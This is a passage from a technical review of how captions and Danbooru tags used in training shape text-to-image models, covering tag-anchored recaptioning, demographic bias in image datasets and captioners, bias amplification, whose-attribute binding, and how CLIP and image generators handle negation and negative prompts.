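| DataComp, Gemma | 10.1 / 13.1 | 5.7% / 8.0% |

The new instructions alone added 3.0 to 3.6 supported claims per caption, but they also added false ones. In the first row, claims answered "no" rose from about 0.25 to 0.46 per caption. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a false claim harms a generator more than a true one helps it, so the new instructions may not be a net benefit.

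The 64-word limit also favors the new instructions. On Conceptual 12M, the plain captions averaged 328 words and the new ones 187, so the plain captions may make many of the same claims later in the text. A generator that can use the whole caption might therefore benefit less from the new instructions. They matter more with a CLIP encoder, which takes about 75 word pieces at a time. Nearly all of the new captions are longer than that, so the generator receives only the beginning unless the developer encodes them in parts.

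Even the plain instructions produced captions with a recognizable style. Nearly 93% of them contained "this is", 56% contained "likely" and 39% contained "vibrant". The most common opening was "this is a close up". The researchers' list of stock openings did not include such phrases, so a set can score near zero in the table of seven comparisons and still have its own repeated phrases.

### Old tags inside new captions

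For Danbooru images, Oh and colleagues gave their captioner the volunteers' tags and the rating along with the picture. They instructed it to "Treat provided booru tags as grounding anchors" and to open with the character's name if the post had one. If the post had no name, the captioner was to describe the figure only by what is visible.

The tags can affect the caption in several ways. Take the imaginary drawing of March 7th in the snow:

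- **A name:** The captioner can write "March 7th" because a volunteer identified her. For a less famous character, it would probably have no other way to know.
- **A specialized term:** A captioner without tags might write "pigtails". With the tag, it may write "two side up", which keeps Danbooru's definition in the training text.
- **A missing tag:** If she wears a scarf that nobody tagged, the captioner can still see it and mention it.
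- **A wrong tag:** If nobody had corrected "twintails", the captioner might have repeated the mistake. The instructions explain how to choose among several names, but not what to do when a general tag contradicts the picture.

Tag-anchored captions should therefore repair omissions better than confusions. An untagged scarf is easy to see, but "long hair" and "very long hair" have no clear boundary, so the captioner is unlikely to overrule the tag. Oh and colleagues did not measure how often their captions repeat a tag or correct one. They found more false claims in the new Danbooru captions (5.8%) than in the new captions for photographs (3.0% to 3.5%). Wrong tags could be one reason, but drawings may just be harder for models to describe or judge.

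If a tagger supplied some of the tags, a labeling habit can pass from volunteers to the tagger, from its tags to a captioner, and from the captions to a generator. In the caption, the habit is part of a fluent sentence, and a developer who reads it cannot tell whether a word came from the picture or from a tag.

### Whether recaptioning ends the dependence on hobbyists

For photographs, there is a fairly strong case that the original alt-text, such as a shop owner's description of a chair, no longer determines what a generator learns. Developers can discard it and still get captions that name objects, colors and materials, and stronger captioners produce better training text. Some human text remains in the process, because captioners learn from captions that people wrote, and OpenAI kept 5% of the original text.

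For anime, the evidence supports keeping tags. Users often ask for characters and artists by name, and a captioner cannot identify most of them from the picture. Oh and colleagues could have left out the tags but chose to build on them, and Anima's developers likewise train on tags and sentences together. The audit's collections of user prompts contained sentences but no booru-style tag lists, so its results do not show whether the new captions would help people who prompt in tags.

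Captioning models also add their own habits to the labels. Danbooru's volunteers omit small scarves and disagree about hair length, while captioning models call things "vibrant", make up plant names and get positions wrong. Volunteers make different mistakes, which keeps some variety in the text, but a single model with one set of instructions can repeat the same mistake across millions of images.

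A captioner's habits are much easier to change, though. Oh and colleagues produced about 90 captions per second on eight processors. At that speed, recaptioning all 11.3 million of their Danbooru images would take about 35 hours, whereas adding the missing tags by hand would take 18 years of full-time work. Volunteers' conventions are easier to look up, because they publish their definitions in a wiki and argue about them in public. Users can look up a captioner's conventions only if its developer releases the instructions, as Oh and colleagues did, and even then the instructions don't mention habits such as using "vibrant".

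## Bias in labels that describe people

A captioning model that calls everything "vibrant" does little harm. Labels for people matter more, because a user who types only "mechanic" leaves the image model to choose a gender, an age and a skin color. Training data can bias that choice in three ways:

- **Who appears:** Pictures with a given label may mostly show one group.
- **Which words exist:** The vocabulary may include insults, or words for things that nobody can see in a picture.
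- **When people mention a trait:** If people write "female mechanic" but rarely "male mechanic", the plain word "mechanic" comes to mean a man.

### Who appears in the pictures

Danbooru has many more female characters than male ones, and the tag "1girl" is on about 70% of posts. Park and colleagues trace this surplus to anime and manga, where female characters are often more prominent. They warn that models trained on the site may do worse with male characters. They saw large gaps in version 0.1 of Illustrious and say that removing "unfocused annotations" later solved the problem, but they don't explain that phrase or give before-and-after figures. They also added generated images to the training set, so better labels may explain only part of the improvement.

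Danbooru's person-count tags name both genders, so a user can ask for a man with "1boy". The surplus of female images should therefore matter most when a prompt doesn't specify gender. Even "1boy" was not always enough, since version 0.1 misread "doctor" in a prompt that began with that tag.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*) used software to find and label about 200 million people in LAION-400M, a collection of photographs from the web. More appeared to be men (about 42%) than women (35%), and the rest were unclear or in groups the software could not separate. About 28% appeared to be white, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. For more than half, the software found no clear sign of race or ethnicity.

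These figures describe how people look to others. When two people checked 648 images, their agreement on race and ethnicity was 0.654 with each other and averaged 0.638 with the software, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Only 17% of the images with people showed both men and women. Alt-text describes a whole image, so a caption's words usually appear with just one gender, and a model can easily link them to that gender.

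### Which words exist for people

ImageNet, a collection of 14.2 million images, shows how a vocabulary can create bias before anyone looks at a picture. Its creators took nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database from the last century, searched the web for pictures of each, and paid people to confirm that the pictures fit. The full collection has 2,832 categories of people, but the version most researchers use has only three: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

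Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, reviewed all of ImageNet's categories for people. Twelve graduate students first flagged categories that were offensive, such as slurs, or sensitive, such as labels for religion or sexual orientation. Paid workers then rated how easily each remaining word brings an image to mind, from 1 to 5. The researchers recommended against training recognition models on words that scored below 4.

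| Person categories | Number | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Acceptable, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left after both steps | 158 | 133,697 |

Words that are hard to picture cause a less obvious problem than slurs. A photograph seldom shows whether someone is Bahamian, but a search engine will still return pictures for the word, and it favors distinctive ones, such as people in traditional costume. Workers asked whether one of these pictures shows a Bahamian also tend to answer yes. A model trained on these labels then learns that Bahamians wear traditional costume.

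A model can be accurate on a hard-to-picture label without learning what it means. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the acceptable categories. It was right 63.8% of the time on words that are easy to picture and 53.0% on the others. But it reached 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed old artifacts instead of people.

The words that remain after filtering can still have biased pictures. "Mother" passed both steps, yet its pictures mainly show women holding children. The ratings were also imperfect. "Daughter" scored 5.0, although nothing visible distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman.

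Danbooru's rule of tagging what is visible prevents some of this bias. A volunteer who follows it would not tag a character "philanthropist" for having a kind face. The rule helps less with tags such as "tsundere", which describe a personality.

### When people mention a trait

Linguists call a category "marked" when people name it explicitly and "unmarked" when they treat it as the default. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) gives whiteness and masculinity as examples of unmarked social categories.

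Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, looked for this habit in a collection of more than 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions by paid workers. He searched for descriptions that gave a baby's race or ethnicity, then sorted all 697 images with the word "baby" in a description by hand. Ninety-one of them showed no baby or did not fit his three groups. These are the counts for the rest, with percentages calculated from them:

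| Babies | Images | Images with a racial or ethnic label | Descriptions with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 | 5 of 2,520 (0.2%) |
| Asian | 66 | 3 | 9 of 330 (2.7%) |
| Black | 36 | 4 | 8 of 180 (4.4%) |

Workers labeled the race of Black babies about 22 times as often as that of white babies, although the comparison rests on 22 descriptions. In some of the Asian cases, the label described the mother rather than the baby.

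The table also shows that who appears in the images can matter more than who gets a label. White babies make up 83.2% of these images and 83.6% of the descriptions without a label. A model trained on them would usually draw a white baby because most of the babies are white, and the workers' labeling habit would barely change that. The habit matters more for the phrase "white baby", which workers used for a baby in only four descriptions.

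For gender and occupation, mentions change the default much more. Seshadri and colleagues found that captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 mechanics in the training images are women:

- Women whose caption gives no gender: 20 × 0.32 = 6.4
- Men whose caption gives no gender: 80 × 0.70 = 56

In captions that don't mention gender, women are then 6.4 of 62.4 mechanics, or about 10%, which is half their share in the pictures. A model trained on these captions would learn that lower share for the word "mechanic".

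Model behavior gives some further evidence of a white default. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared CLIP's match scores for "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person" on white faces. The plain phrase scored higher for 51%, 54% and 33% of the faces in three datasets. This is not a strong preference, but for Black and Asian faces the phrase that named the race tended to score higher.

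People also add details that the picture doesn't show. Van Miltenburg discusses a photograph of a man with crossed arms facing a blond woman. Three of the five descriptions identify one of them as the other's boss or manager, and two of these explicitly state that the woman is being told off. Other workers called dark-skinned people "African-American" regardless of where the photograph was taken. A model trained on such text learns these guesses as if they were visible in the image.

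Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions in LAION-400M for 63 words related to crime. Men appeared with these words 57% more often than their share of the collection would predict. The figure was 51% for people who looked Black and 206% for people who looked Middle Eastern, while people who looked white or East Asian appeared 22% less often than expected. A caption with a crime word may describe a victim or a police officer, so these figures do not measure how many captions accuse the person pictured. But a model that links words to whole images may not learn to distinguish these cases.

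### When a model seems to exaggerate its training data

Researchers speak of bias amplification when a model's output is more lopsided than its training data. Seshadri and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion for it with 62 occupations. For each one, they generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used CLIP to classify the gender of the faces. They then calculated

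amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training images. For the engineers described earlier, G was 10 and T was 25, so amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. Measured only against training images whose captions gave no gender, where T was also 10, it was zero.

The average across occupations also shrank as the researchers made the training captions and the prompts more alike:

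| Comparison | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded like the prompts, without gender words | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The wording affects more than gender. Captions with "president" often refer to the head of a company or club, while the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produced national leaders. Comparing the two groups therefore measures a difference in what "president" means as well as any bias.

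The last row of the table is lower partly because many captions state the gender, and the model draws a stated gender correctly 98% of the time. With captions that do not state it, amplification was 2.05 points. The researchers could not explain all of the remaining amplification. In the 4.35-point comparison, amplification was 1.11 points for the prompt that asked for a "face" and 8.72 points for the one that asked for a "portrait photo". They also could not examine the data behind Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which may add bias of its own.

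The right fix depends on where the bias comes from. If a model exaggerates what it learned, a developer should look at the training method or how the program makes pictures. If it faithfully reproduces what it learned from captions that leave gender out, changing the training method may do little, but rewriting those captions could help. Seshadri and colleagues suggest making training captions more like the prompts people use.

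Even if the model does not amplify the bias in its training captions, a user who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only one time in ten, and the developer is still responsible for choosing those captions. A finding of "no amplification" compares the pictures with the captions, not with the real workforce.

Girrbach and colleagues later tested the link between data and output on a much larger vocabulary. For each of more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they measured the share of women in LAION-400M images captioned with the word and in pictures that Stable Diffusion made from it. The training shares accounted for about 64% of the variation in the generated shares. They included both captions that state a gender and captions that don't, so differences in how often gender is mentioned may explain some of the remaining variation. Their results for race were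 inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

Some bias arises after training. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, kept trained models fixed and changed only the settings for generating images, such as the number of steps and the amount of fresh noise added. They tested small models trained on deliberately biased sets of digits and faces, as well as Stable Diffusion. The settings alone could make the output more or less biased than the training data. Two researchers who test the same model with different settings could therefore disagree about whether it amplifies bias.

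### How captioning models describe people

Developers can replace uneven human captions with model-written ones, but captioning models have defaults too. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, compared COCO's human captions with three sets of richer captions that language models had helped to write for the same photographs:

| Captions | Average length (tokens) | Objects mentioned | Wrong gender | Gap between men and women |
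|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (human) | 11.3 | 42.6% | 0% | 7.0 |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 44.6% | 1.4% | 7.6 |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 59.4% | 3.2% | 9.9 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 61.7% | 2.5% | 24.9 |

The last column shows how much the chance of mentioning an object differs between pictures of men and pictures of women, in percentage points averaged over objects. ShareGPT4V's captions, for example, were much more likely to mention a handbag in a picture of a man than of a woman, which resembles the human habit of mentioning what is unusual. COCO probably has a zero for wrong gender because its captions served as the reference.

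Hirota and colleagues also trained captioning models on each set and report that those trained on the richer captions increased gender bias by 30.9% on average. They did not train image generators, so it is unclear how much of this bias would appear in generated images.

Newer captioners are more careful, at least when nobody asks them to guess. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four models more than 800 generated pictures of workers whose gender was impossible to see. Asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always wrote "the person" or something similarly neutral. The fourth, LLaVA, often wrote that the worker was male. When the researchers made the models choose between "male" and "female", all four leaned heavily toward "male":

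| Job | Women in the US workforce | LLaVA volunteers "male" | "Male" when forced to choose (four models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | 8% | 80% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 43% | 82–88% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 57% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 7% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 8% | 88–97% |

A developer's choice of captioner and instructions can therefore change what a generator learns from the same picture. A captioner instructed to state everyone's gender could write "man" for most florists whose faces aren't visible. A neutral caption avoids that mistake, but the generator then learns the gender of florists from whoever appears in the other pictures.

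Captions that name race can be far less reliable than those that name gender. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA on close-up photographs of faces and found that it identified gender correctly 96% of the time. It identified race correctly for 99% of East Asian faces, 89% of Black faces and 80% of white faces, but only 24% of Latino, 22% of Middle Eastern and 8% of Southeast Asian faces. People also disagree about some of these categories. Still, if a generator were trained on such labels, most Southeast Asian faces in its training data would be labeled as another group.

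*VIGNETTE* (2025) reports a similar pattern for other traits. Three models were worse at identifying people from marginalized groups, and they often failed to recognize Sikhs even when a turban was visible.

Captioning models have also learned to leave whiteness unmentioned. *VisBias* (2025) lists the words that most distinguish models' descriptions of each group from their descriptions of white men. For three of five captioning models, the list for Asian people includes "Asian". None of the five lists for white people includes "white", though one includes "blond".

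### Danbooru's vocabulary on Civitai

Labels made for anime also end up on photographs of real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) studies Civitai, a site where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. It uses data on 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models from late 2022 to the end of 2024. About 221,000 of the models were adapters, and 15% of those imitated an identifiable real person.

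Researchers examined the 40,000 most downloaded models to find out how people had labeled the training pictures. Some model files include the training tags or captions. The researchers identified the likely labeling method for about 11,000 models, in which at least five terms matched a known vocabulary. More than 70% of those matched Danbooru's vocabulary, and 14% matched CLIP Interrogator, a general captioner that writes phrases about subject, medium and style. Of the models that imitated real people, 42.6% used tags derived from Danbooru.

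Popular training programs come with Danbooru-based taggers, so many users probably got this vocabulary without looking for it. The 70% figure may not hold for the other 29,000 models, whose files had no usable labels. A vocabulary match also can't show whether a tagger produced the tags or someone typed them by hand. It is unclear from the study whether the 42.6% counts only models with readable labels.

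Danbooru has many sexually explicit tags. About half of the models with readable labels included at least one sexual tag, and smaller shares included labels for abusive content. Wagner and Cetinic argue that this is how taggers carry a niche community's norms into general use.

The count alone can't show how much harm the labels do, because the training pictures are mostly unavailable and the researchers could not check whether each sexual tag described its picture correctly. An accurate tag may even help keep sexual content out of other pictures. Park and colleagues found that when training sometimes dropped explicit tags, Illustrious occasionally made sexual pictures nobody had asked for. Keeping the tags every time let users exclude the content. A tagger does more damage when it puts a sexual tag on an ordinary photograph, because the model then learns to connect the two.

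Even an accurate Danbooru tag can describe a photograph poorly. The site's tag for a single female character is "1girl" whatever her age, so a tagger can give a photograph of a 50-year-old woman the same label as a drawing of a schoolgirl. In a sample of Civitai's images, Wagner and Cetinic estimated that the women were 24 on average and the men 31, but they did not test whether the labels contribute to that difference.

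They did run a small test of what popular models produce by default. They prompted the ten most downloaded full models and two general models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, with only the word "woman" or "man". Most of the women in the images were nude, while many of the men wore professional clothes. The contrast was weaker in the two general models, which most of the others are based on.

The researchers used the same settings and starting noise each time, so the test consists of 24 pictures. These show a striking pattern across models, but they are too few to estimate how often any one model would produce a nude. The test also doesn't show whether the training pictures, the labels or the developers' preferences caused the difference.

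### What users and platforms add

The images on Civitai also reflect what people want to make. In a sample of about 40,000 images, Wagner and Cetinic's software found 6.24 female figures for every male one. The share of images that the site rated unsuitable for all ages rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Labels alone can't explain much of this, because users choose the models, write the prompts and decide which pictures to post. The software that rates images is more likely to misjudge pictures of women as explicit than pictures of men.

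Model makers also use tags to advertise their models and help visitors find them. These tags are separate from the models' training labels. About 21% of models advertised with the tag "woman" also had the tag "sexy", compared with 1.3% for "man".

Civitai rewards popularity. Users can give creators a virtual currency called Buzz, and the site ran a leaderboard for people who made models of celebrities. Wagner and Cetinic believe that such incentives encourage sensational content and that popular tags spread because they make a model easier to find. Their data fit this account, but they did not compare Civitai with a similar site that has no rewards. Civitai has since banned models of real people, but about 5,000 of these models reportedly moved to Hugging Face.

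Programs that process a prompt before it reaches the image model can also add bias. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found more demographic bias in image generators that use large language models to interpret prompts than in those that do not. The language model's hidden instructions affected which people appeared in the pictures.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, show how hard it is to work backward from output to cause. They gave five generators 3,217 prompts that did not mention gender and analyzed about 2.3 million of the resulting pictures. Women appeared mostly in scenes of care and men in technical or physical work. Any of the causes above could produce that pattern, so a researcher has to change one thing at a time:

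| Possible cause | What to change, with everything else the same |
|---|---|
| Who appears | The training pictures |
| Labels | The text attached to the same pictures |
| Prompt processing | The hidden instructions or the rewriting program |
| Picture-making settings | The guidance weight, number of steps or added noise |
| User demand | Who writes the prompts |
| Platform incentives | The rewards or rules for posting |

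Brack and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of labels. When they changed only the captions, the balance of men and women in their generator's pictures of people at work shifted. Nobody has published an equivalent test for Danbooru tags. A simple version would be to train two adapters on the same photographs of women, one with labels from a Danbooru-based tagger and one with plain descriptions, and compare several hundred pictures made from the prompt "woman".

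## Why prompts fail, and when the labels are to blame

When a prompt produces the wrong picture, the training labels are only one possible cause. The text encoder may have lost part of the sentence, the request may require arithmetic, or the prompt may never have said what the user meant. The picture alone seldom shows which of these happened. Changing one thing at a time often does:

| Possible cause | Example | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
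|---|---|---|---|
| No label for the concept | "covering wound with left hand" | Add the words to existing pictures, and train again | The prompt starts to work |
| One label with two meanings | "1boy, doctor" | Use another word for the same thing | The other word works |
| Labels don't say what belongs to whom | Two people in different colors | Train on the same pictures with full sentences | The colors stop swapping |
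| Text encoder loses word order | The same prompt, with a model trained on sentences | Train with another encoder on the same captions | The colors stop swapping |
| "No" and "without" have little effect | "a desk without a lamp" | Move "lamp" to the negative prompt | The lamp disappears |
| The request needs reasoning | 23 dice that add up to 131 | Have a language model work out the details first | The detailed prompt works |

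A concept can also be rare in the training pictures, or appear there with only one character. Fixing either problem requires different pictures as well as different words.

### When the vocabulary has no word for it

Park and colleagues report that Illustrious draws "sword" and "stained glass" accurately but struggles with "covering wound with left hand". They blame a lack of data for such specific actions. Danbooru may have few drawings of the action, or it may have plenty whose tags mention the injury but not what the hand is doing. Only the second is a labeling problem. Tags can describe actions, such as "holding tripod", but few people would search for one as specific as covering a wound with the left hand.

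When a model fails to draw an action named in a prompt, the cause may be missing labels or a shortage of pictures. To find out which, a developer could collect drawings of the action and train two adapters on them, one with the original tags and one with a phrase for the action added. If only the second adapter follows the prompt, the missing words were to blame. If the developer finds hardly any drawings, the problem was a shortage of pictures.

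A prompt's wording can make it harder to tell why the prompt failed. Version 0.1 of Illustrious had trouble with ordinary sentences, especially long ones, because it was trained on tags. A five-word phrase may fail partly because it doesn't look like a tag.

### When one word has two meanings

The prompt "1boy, doctor, masterpiece, looking at viewer" failed in version 0.1 of Illustrious, possibly because "doctor" is also the name of a character, or because there were too few male characters in the training data.

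A user can tell these explanations apart by changing one word of the prompt. If "1boy, chef" produces a male chef and "1boy, physician" a male doctor, the word "doctor" is the problem. If prompts for other jobs also fail to produce men, the shortage of male characters is the more likely cause.

The same prompt works in a later picture, after the developers had removed some annotations and added generated images with captions. Because they made several changes, this one example can't show which of them helped.

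Danbooru's qualifiers in parentheses would not fully separate the two tags, because both would still contain the word "doctor", and a text encoder may turn them into similar numbers. Renaming the character's tag in the training text so that the two tags share no words would be a cleaner test of whether the label caused the failure.

### When a list cannot say whose shirt is red

Suppose two drawings each show a boy and a girl. In one, the boy wears a red shirt and the girl a blue one. In the other, the colors are reversed. A careful volunteer would give both drawings the same tags:

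*1boy, 1girl, blue shirt, red shirt*

No text encoder can recover the difference, because the two texts are identical. A model trained on such lists learns that either arrangement is possible. If the boy wears blue in 70% of the drawings, a user who wants him in red should get the right picture about 30% of the time. Rewriting the prompt as a sentence helps only if the model has also learned from sentences.

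Every further detail makes this worse. If all arrangements are equally common, the chances are:

| What differs between the two people | Possible arrangements | Chance of the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Shirt color | 2 | 50% |
| Shirt and hat color | 4 | 25% |
| Shirt, hat and hair color | 8 | 12.5% |

The type of mistake is also a clue to the cause. An ambiguous list should lead to swapped colors but not to two red shirts, because every correctly tagged drawing with "blue shirt" has a blue shirt in it. If a model often draws two red shirts, something other than the missing assignment is probably wrong.

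Park and colleagues acknowledge that tags make it hard to control where several characters are and what each one does. They say the solution is text that describes each character, their positions and their relationships.

Users leave out the same information. *StableSemantics* (Zawar, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) collected 235,000 prompts from a Stable Diffusion chat server between July 2023 and February 2024. The prompts were generally comma-separated lists of descriptions, and they often left the model to guess how the things in them were related. Even a perfect model can only guess who wears red if the user doesn't specify it.

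### Separating the labels from the text encoder

A rival explanation for swapped colors is that the text encoder discards word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2022) argued this about CLIP and similar models in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. A "bag of words" is a text reduced to its words, without their order. A model that treats text this way can't distinguish "a boy in a red shirt and a girl in a blue shirt" from the same sentence with the colors reversed.

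CLIP's training makes this plausible. A batch almost never contains the same caption with two words swapped, so recognizing the words is usually enough to find the right caption. Zawar and colleagues suspect this is also why comma-separated prompts worked well with Stable Diffusion.

Still, the encoder may retain more than these matching tests suggest. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) locates the problem in comparisons between text and images, not in the text alone. An image generator uses the numbers that the encoder produces for the prompt, not CLIP's match score, and those numbers may still reflect word order.

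To separate the two explanations, a developer has to change the captions and the encoder independently. *Lens*, which describes Microsoft's image model, includes both experiments. The models in them were small versions of Lens, trained on the same 130 million images:

- **Same encoder, different captions:** Three models used the same small language model as their encoder. One trained on brief captions such as "a photo of a cat", one on detailed captions, and one on an equal mixture. The model with detailed captions did best.
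- **Same captions, different encoders:** Four models trained on the same English captions, using GPT-OSS or one of three sizes of Qwen3 as the encoder. The developers chose GPT-OSS, reporting that stronger encoders made the model learn faster and follow prompts better.

Both the captions and the encoder therefore matter. But the results are overall scores on a general test, so they don't show how much either one improved color assignment. Zeng and colleagues' mixed results with larger encoders are another reason for caution. Neither Lens experiment used tags or CLIP.

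A direct test for anime models would train four of them on the same drawings. Simple reasoning predicts these results for the boy and the girl:

| Training text | Encoder that loses word order | Encoder that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Tag lists | Colors swap | Colors swap |
| Sentences | Colors swap | Colors are correct |

A weak text encoder can spoil the picture by itself, and so can poor training captions. A developer who improves only the encoder of a model trained on tags might see no gain and wrongly conclude that the encoder was never a problem. Someone who rewrites all the captions but keeps a weak encoder could make the same mistake about the captions.

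### Negation in models that match text and images

Web captions seldom contain words such as "no" and "without", so models have few chances to learn them. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a test of how well CLIP and related models handle such words. It has two kinds of task and about 79,000 examples, drawn from photographs, videos and chest X-rays.

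In the search task, a model has to find a picture that fits a description such as "a beach with no people". In the multiple-choice task, it has to pick the true description of a picture from four options. To make the questions hard, the researchers chose absent objects that usually appear with the ones in the picture. They had a language model reword the sentences so that the test would not depend on one phrasing.

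Most models scored close to 25% on the multiple-choice task, the score expected from random guessing. The best score on everyday photographs was 39%. Versions of CLIP with up to seven times as many parameters did no better.

The average combines very different results for different question types. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer stated what was in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was absent. As with the red car, CLIP disregards "not". For a photograph of a dog with no cat, it tends to score the false caption "This image does not include a dog" higher than the true caption "This image does not include a cat".

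Alhamoud and colleagues then tried to repair CLIP with better captions. They took a collection of about 10 million images, had a language model suggest objects that might have been there, and used a detector to confirm that they were absent. From this they made about 30 million captions that mention missing objects, plus another 40 million arranged as multiple-choice questions. They also trained a version on the collection's original captions, as a control:

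| Extra training | Ordinary search | Search with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Captions with negation | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Captions with negation, plus questions | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

The search columns show how often the right photograph was among the top five results. Negated captions raised the score for search with negation by 9.8 points, but the control, which used only the original captions, raised it by 6.5, about two thirds of that gain. On the multiple-choice task, the original captions made CLIP worse, so the improvement there comes from the negated text.

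The negated captions narrowed the gap between the two kinds of search from 6.8 points to 0.7. The highest multiple-choice score was only 54.4%, and it came from training on questions in the same format, which also reduced accuracy somewhat in ordinary search.

Researchers disagree about what this means. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from how these models compare images with text, and that more negated captions won't remove it. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) cites a theoretical argument that no model of CLIP's type can represent both ordinary content and negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), however, reports that CLIP's text encoder already contains information about negation. Adjusting the encoder's internal numbers in the right direction made the model use this information without large-scale retraining.

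Judging by the results in the table, the labels were only partly to blame. Better captions fixed much of the problem, but even tens of millions of them did not bring CLIP close to a perfect score.

Models that answer questions about pictures have a similar weakness. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 questions that contained a negation, and all the model families did much worse than on the original questions. As the models got larger, their performance first fell, then rose beyond a certain size.

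### Negation in image generators

When a prompt excludes something, it is hard to test whether the image generator followed the instruction. Cups rarely fly, so "a cup that is not flying" will usually produce a correct picture even if "not" has no effect. A model asked for a bench that isn't wooden can also avoid drawing a wooden one by drawing no bench at all.

Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) designed the 4,800 prompts in *NegT2IBench* to avoid both problems. They negated only things that could plausibly have appeared, and a picture of "a non-wooden bench" had to show a bench. They used the prompts to generate 211,200 pictures with eleven configurations of open image models. Nine of the eleven did worse on prompts with one negated statement than on prompts with one positive statement.

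Colors suffered most. Models got 85.0% of pictures right for prompts such as "a red cup" and 31.3% for prompts such as "a non-red cup". Two comparisons help in reading the second figure:

- If the models had ignored "non-red" and picked evenly among the test's ten colors, they would have avoided red about 90% of the time.
- If they had treated "non-red" as "red", they would have been right in at most 15% of pictures.

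The models did better than the second case but far worse than the first. Mentioning the color made it much more likely to appear, so these users would have been better off leaving it out of the prompt.

For distance, the scores were nearly the same with and without negation, at 45.8% for prompts such as "the backpack is near the parking meter" and 43.2% for "not near". The two figures add up to 89%, about what one would expect if "not" made no difference to the picture and some pictures lacked one of the objects. The similar scores therefore don't mean that the models handle "not" well here.

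Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, used a much larger set of prompts, with about 152,000 pairs for the open models. Each pair has a positive and a negated version, such as a desk with and without a lamp. Software scores how clearly the lamp appears in each picture, from 0 to 1, and

sensitivity = score with the positive prompt − score with the negated prompt

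If the lamp scores 0.70 in one picture and 0.66 in the other, the sensitivity is the difference, 0.04. Three open models averaged at most 0.038, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image reached about 0.09. These scores are very low, even allowing that the ideal result is below 1 because requested objects averaged about 0.64.

The software could not classify most of the pairs because the object was too faint even when the prompt asked for it. The study is therefore more reliable as evidence that "without" has a weak effect than as an estimate of how often a given user will see an unwanted lamp. GPT-Image-1.5 is also no longer OpenAI's newest image model.

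Neither benchmark shows how much of the problem comes from captions. When Elfatairy and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder with a version of CLIP trained on negated captions, accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. But the image network had learned from ordinary web captions and had apparently not trained with the new encoder. A fair test would train a generator twice on the same pictures, once with captions that accurately state what is missing from each picture and once without those statements.

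### Why a negative prompt is a different operation

Someone who wants a desk without a lamp can leave "lamp" out of the main prompt and type it in the negative prompt. The program then never has to interpret "no" or "without". It uses the ordinary guidance formula, with the prediction for "lamp" in place of the one for an empty text:

guided prediction = negative + s × (positive − negative)

When the main prompt includes "a desk without a lamp", the program moves the picture toward a text that contains the word "lamp". Putting "lamp" in a negative prompt instead moves the picture away from what that word would produce, which only requires the model to know what a lamp looks like.

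A negative prompt has no effect when the guidance weight s is 1, because the two terms for the negative prompt in the formula cancel, leaving only the positive prediction. CircleStone Labs recommends that setting for the faster version of Anima, so a standard negative prompt should do nothing there.

Applying a negative prompt too early can also distort the picture's structure, according to *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024). *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) summarizes two effects behind this. A negative prompt can at first produce the object it is meant to remove, and once an object has begun to form, later steps tend to keep it. In the 2024 study, applying the negative prompt only in the middle of the process gave better results.

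A negative prompt also affects the whole picture, so using "red" as one to get a non-red cup pushes red out of the tablecloth too.

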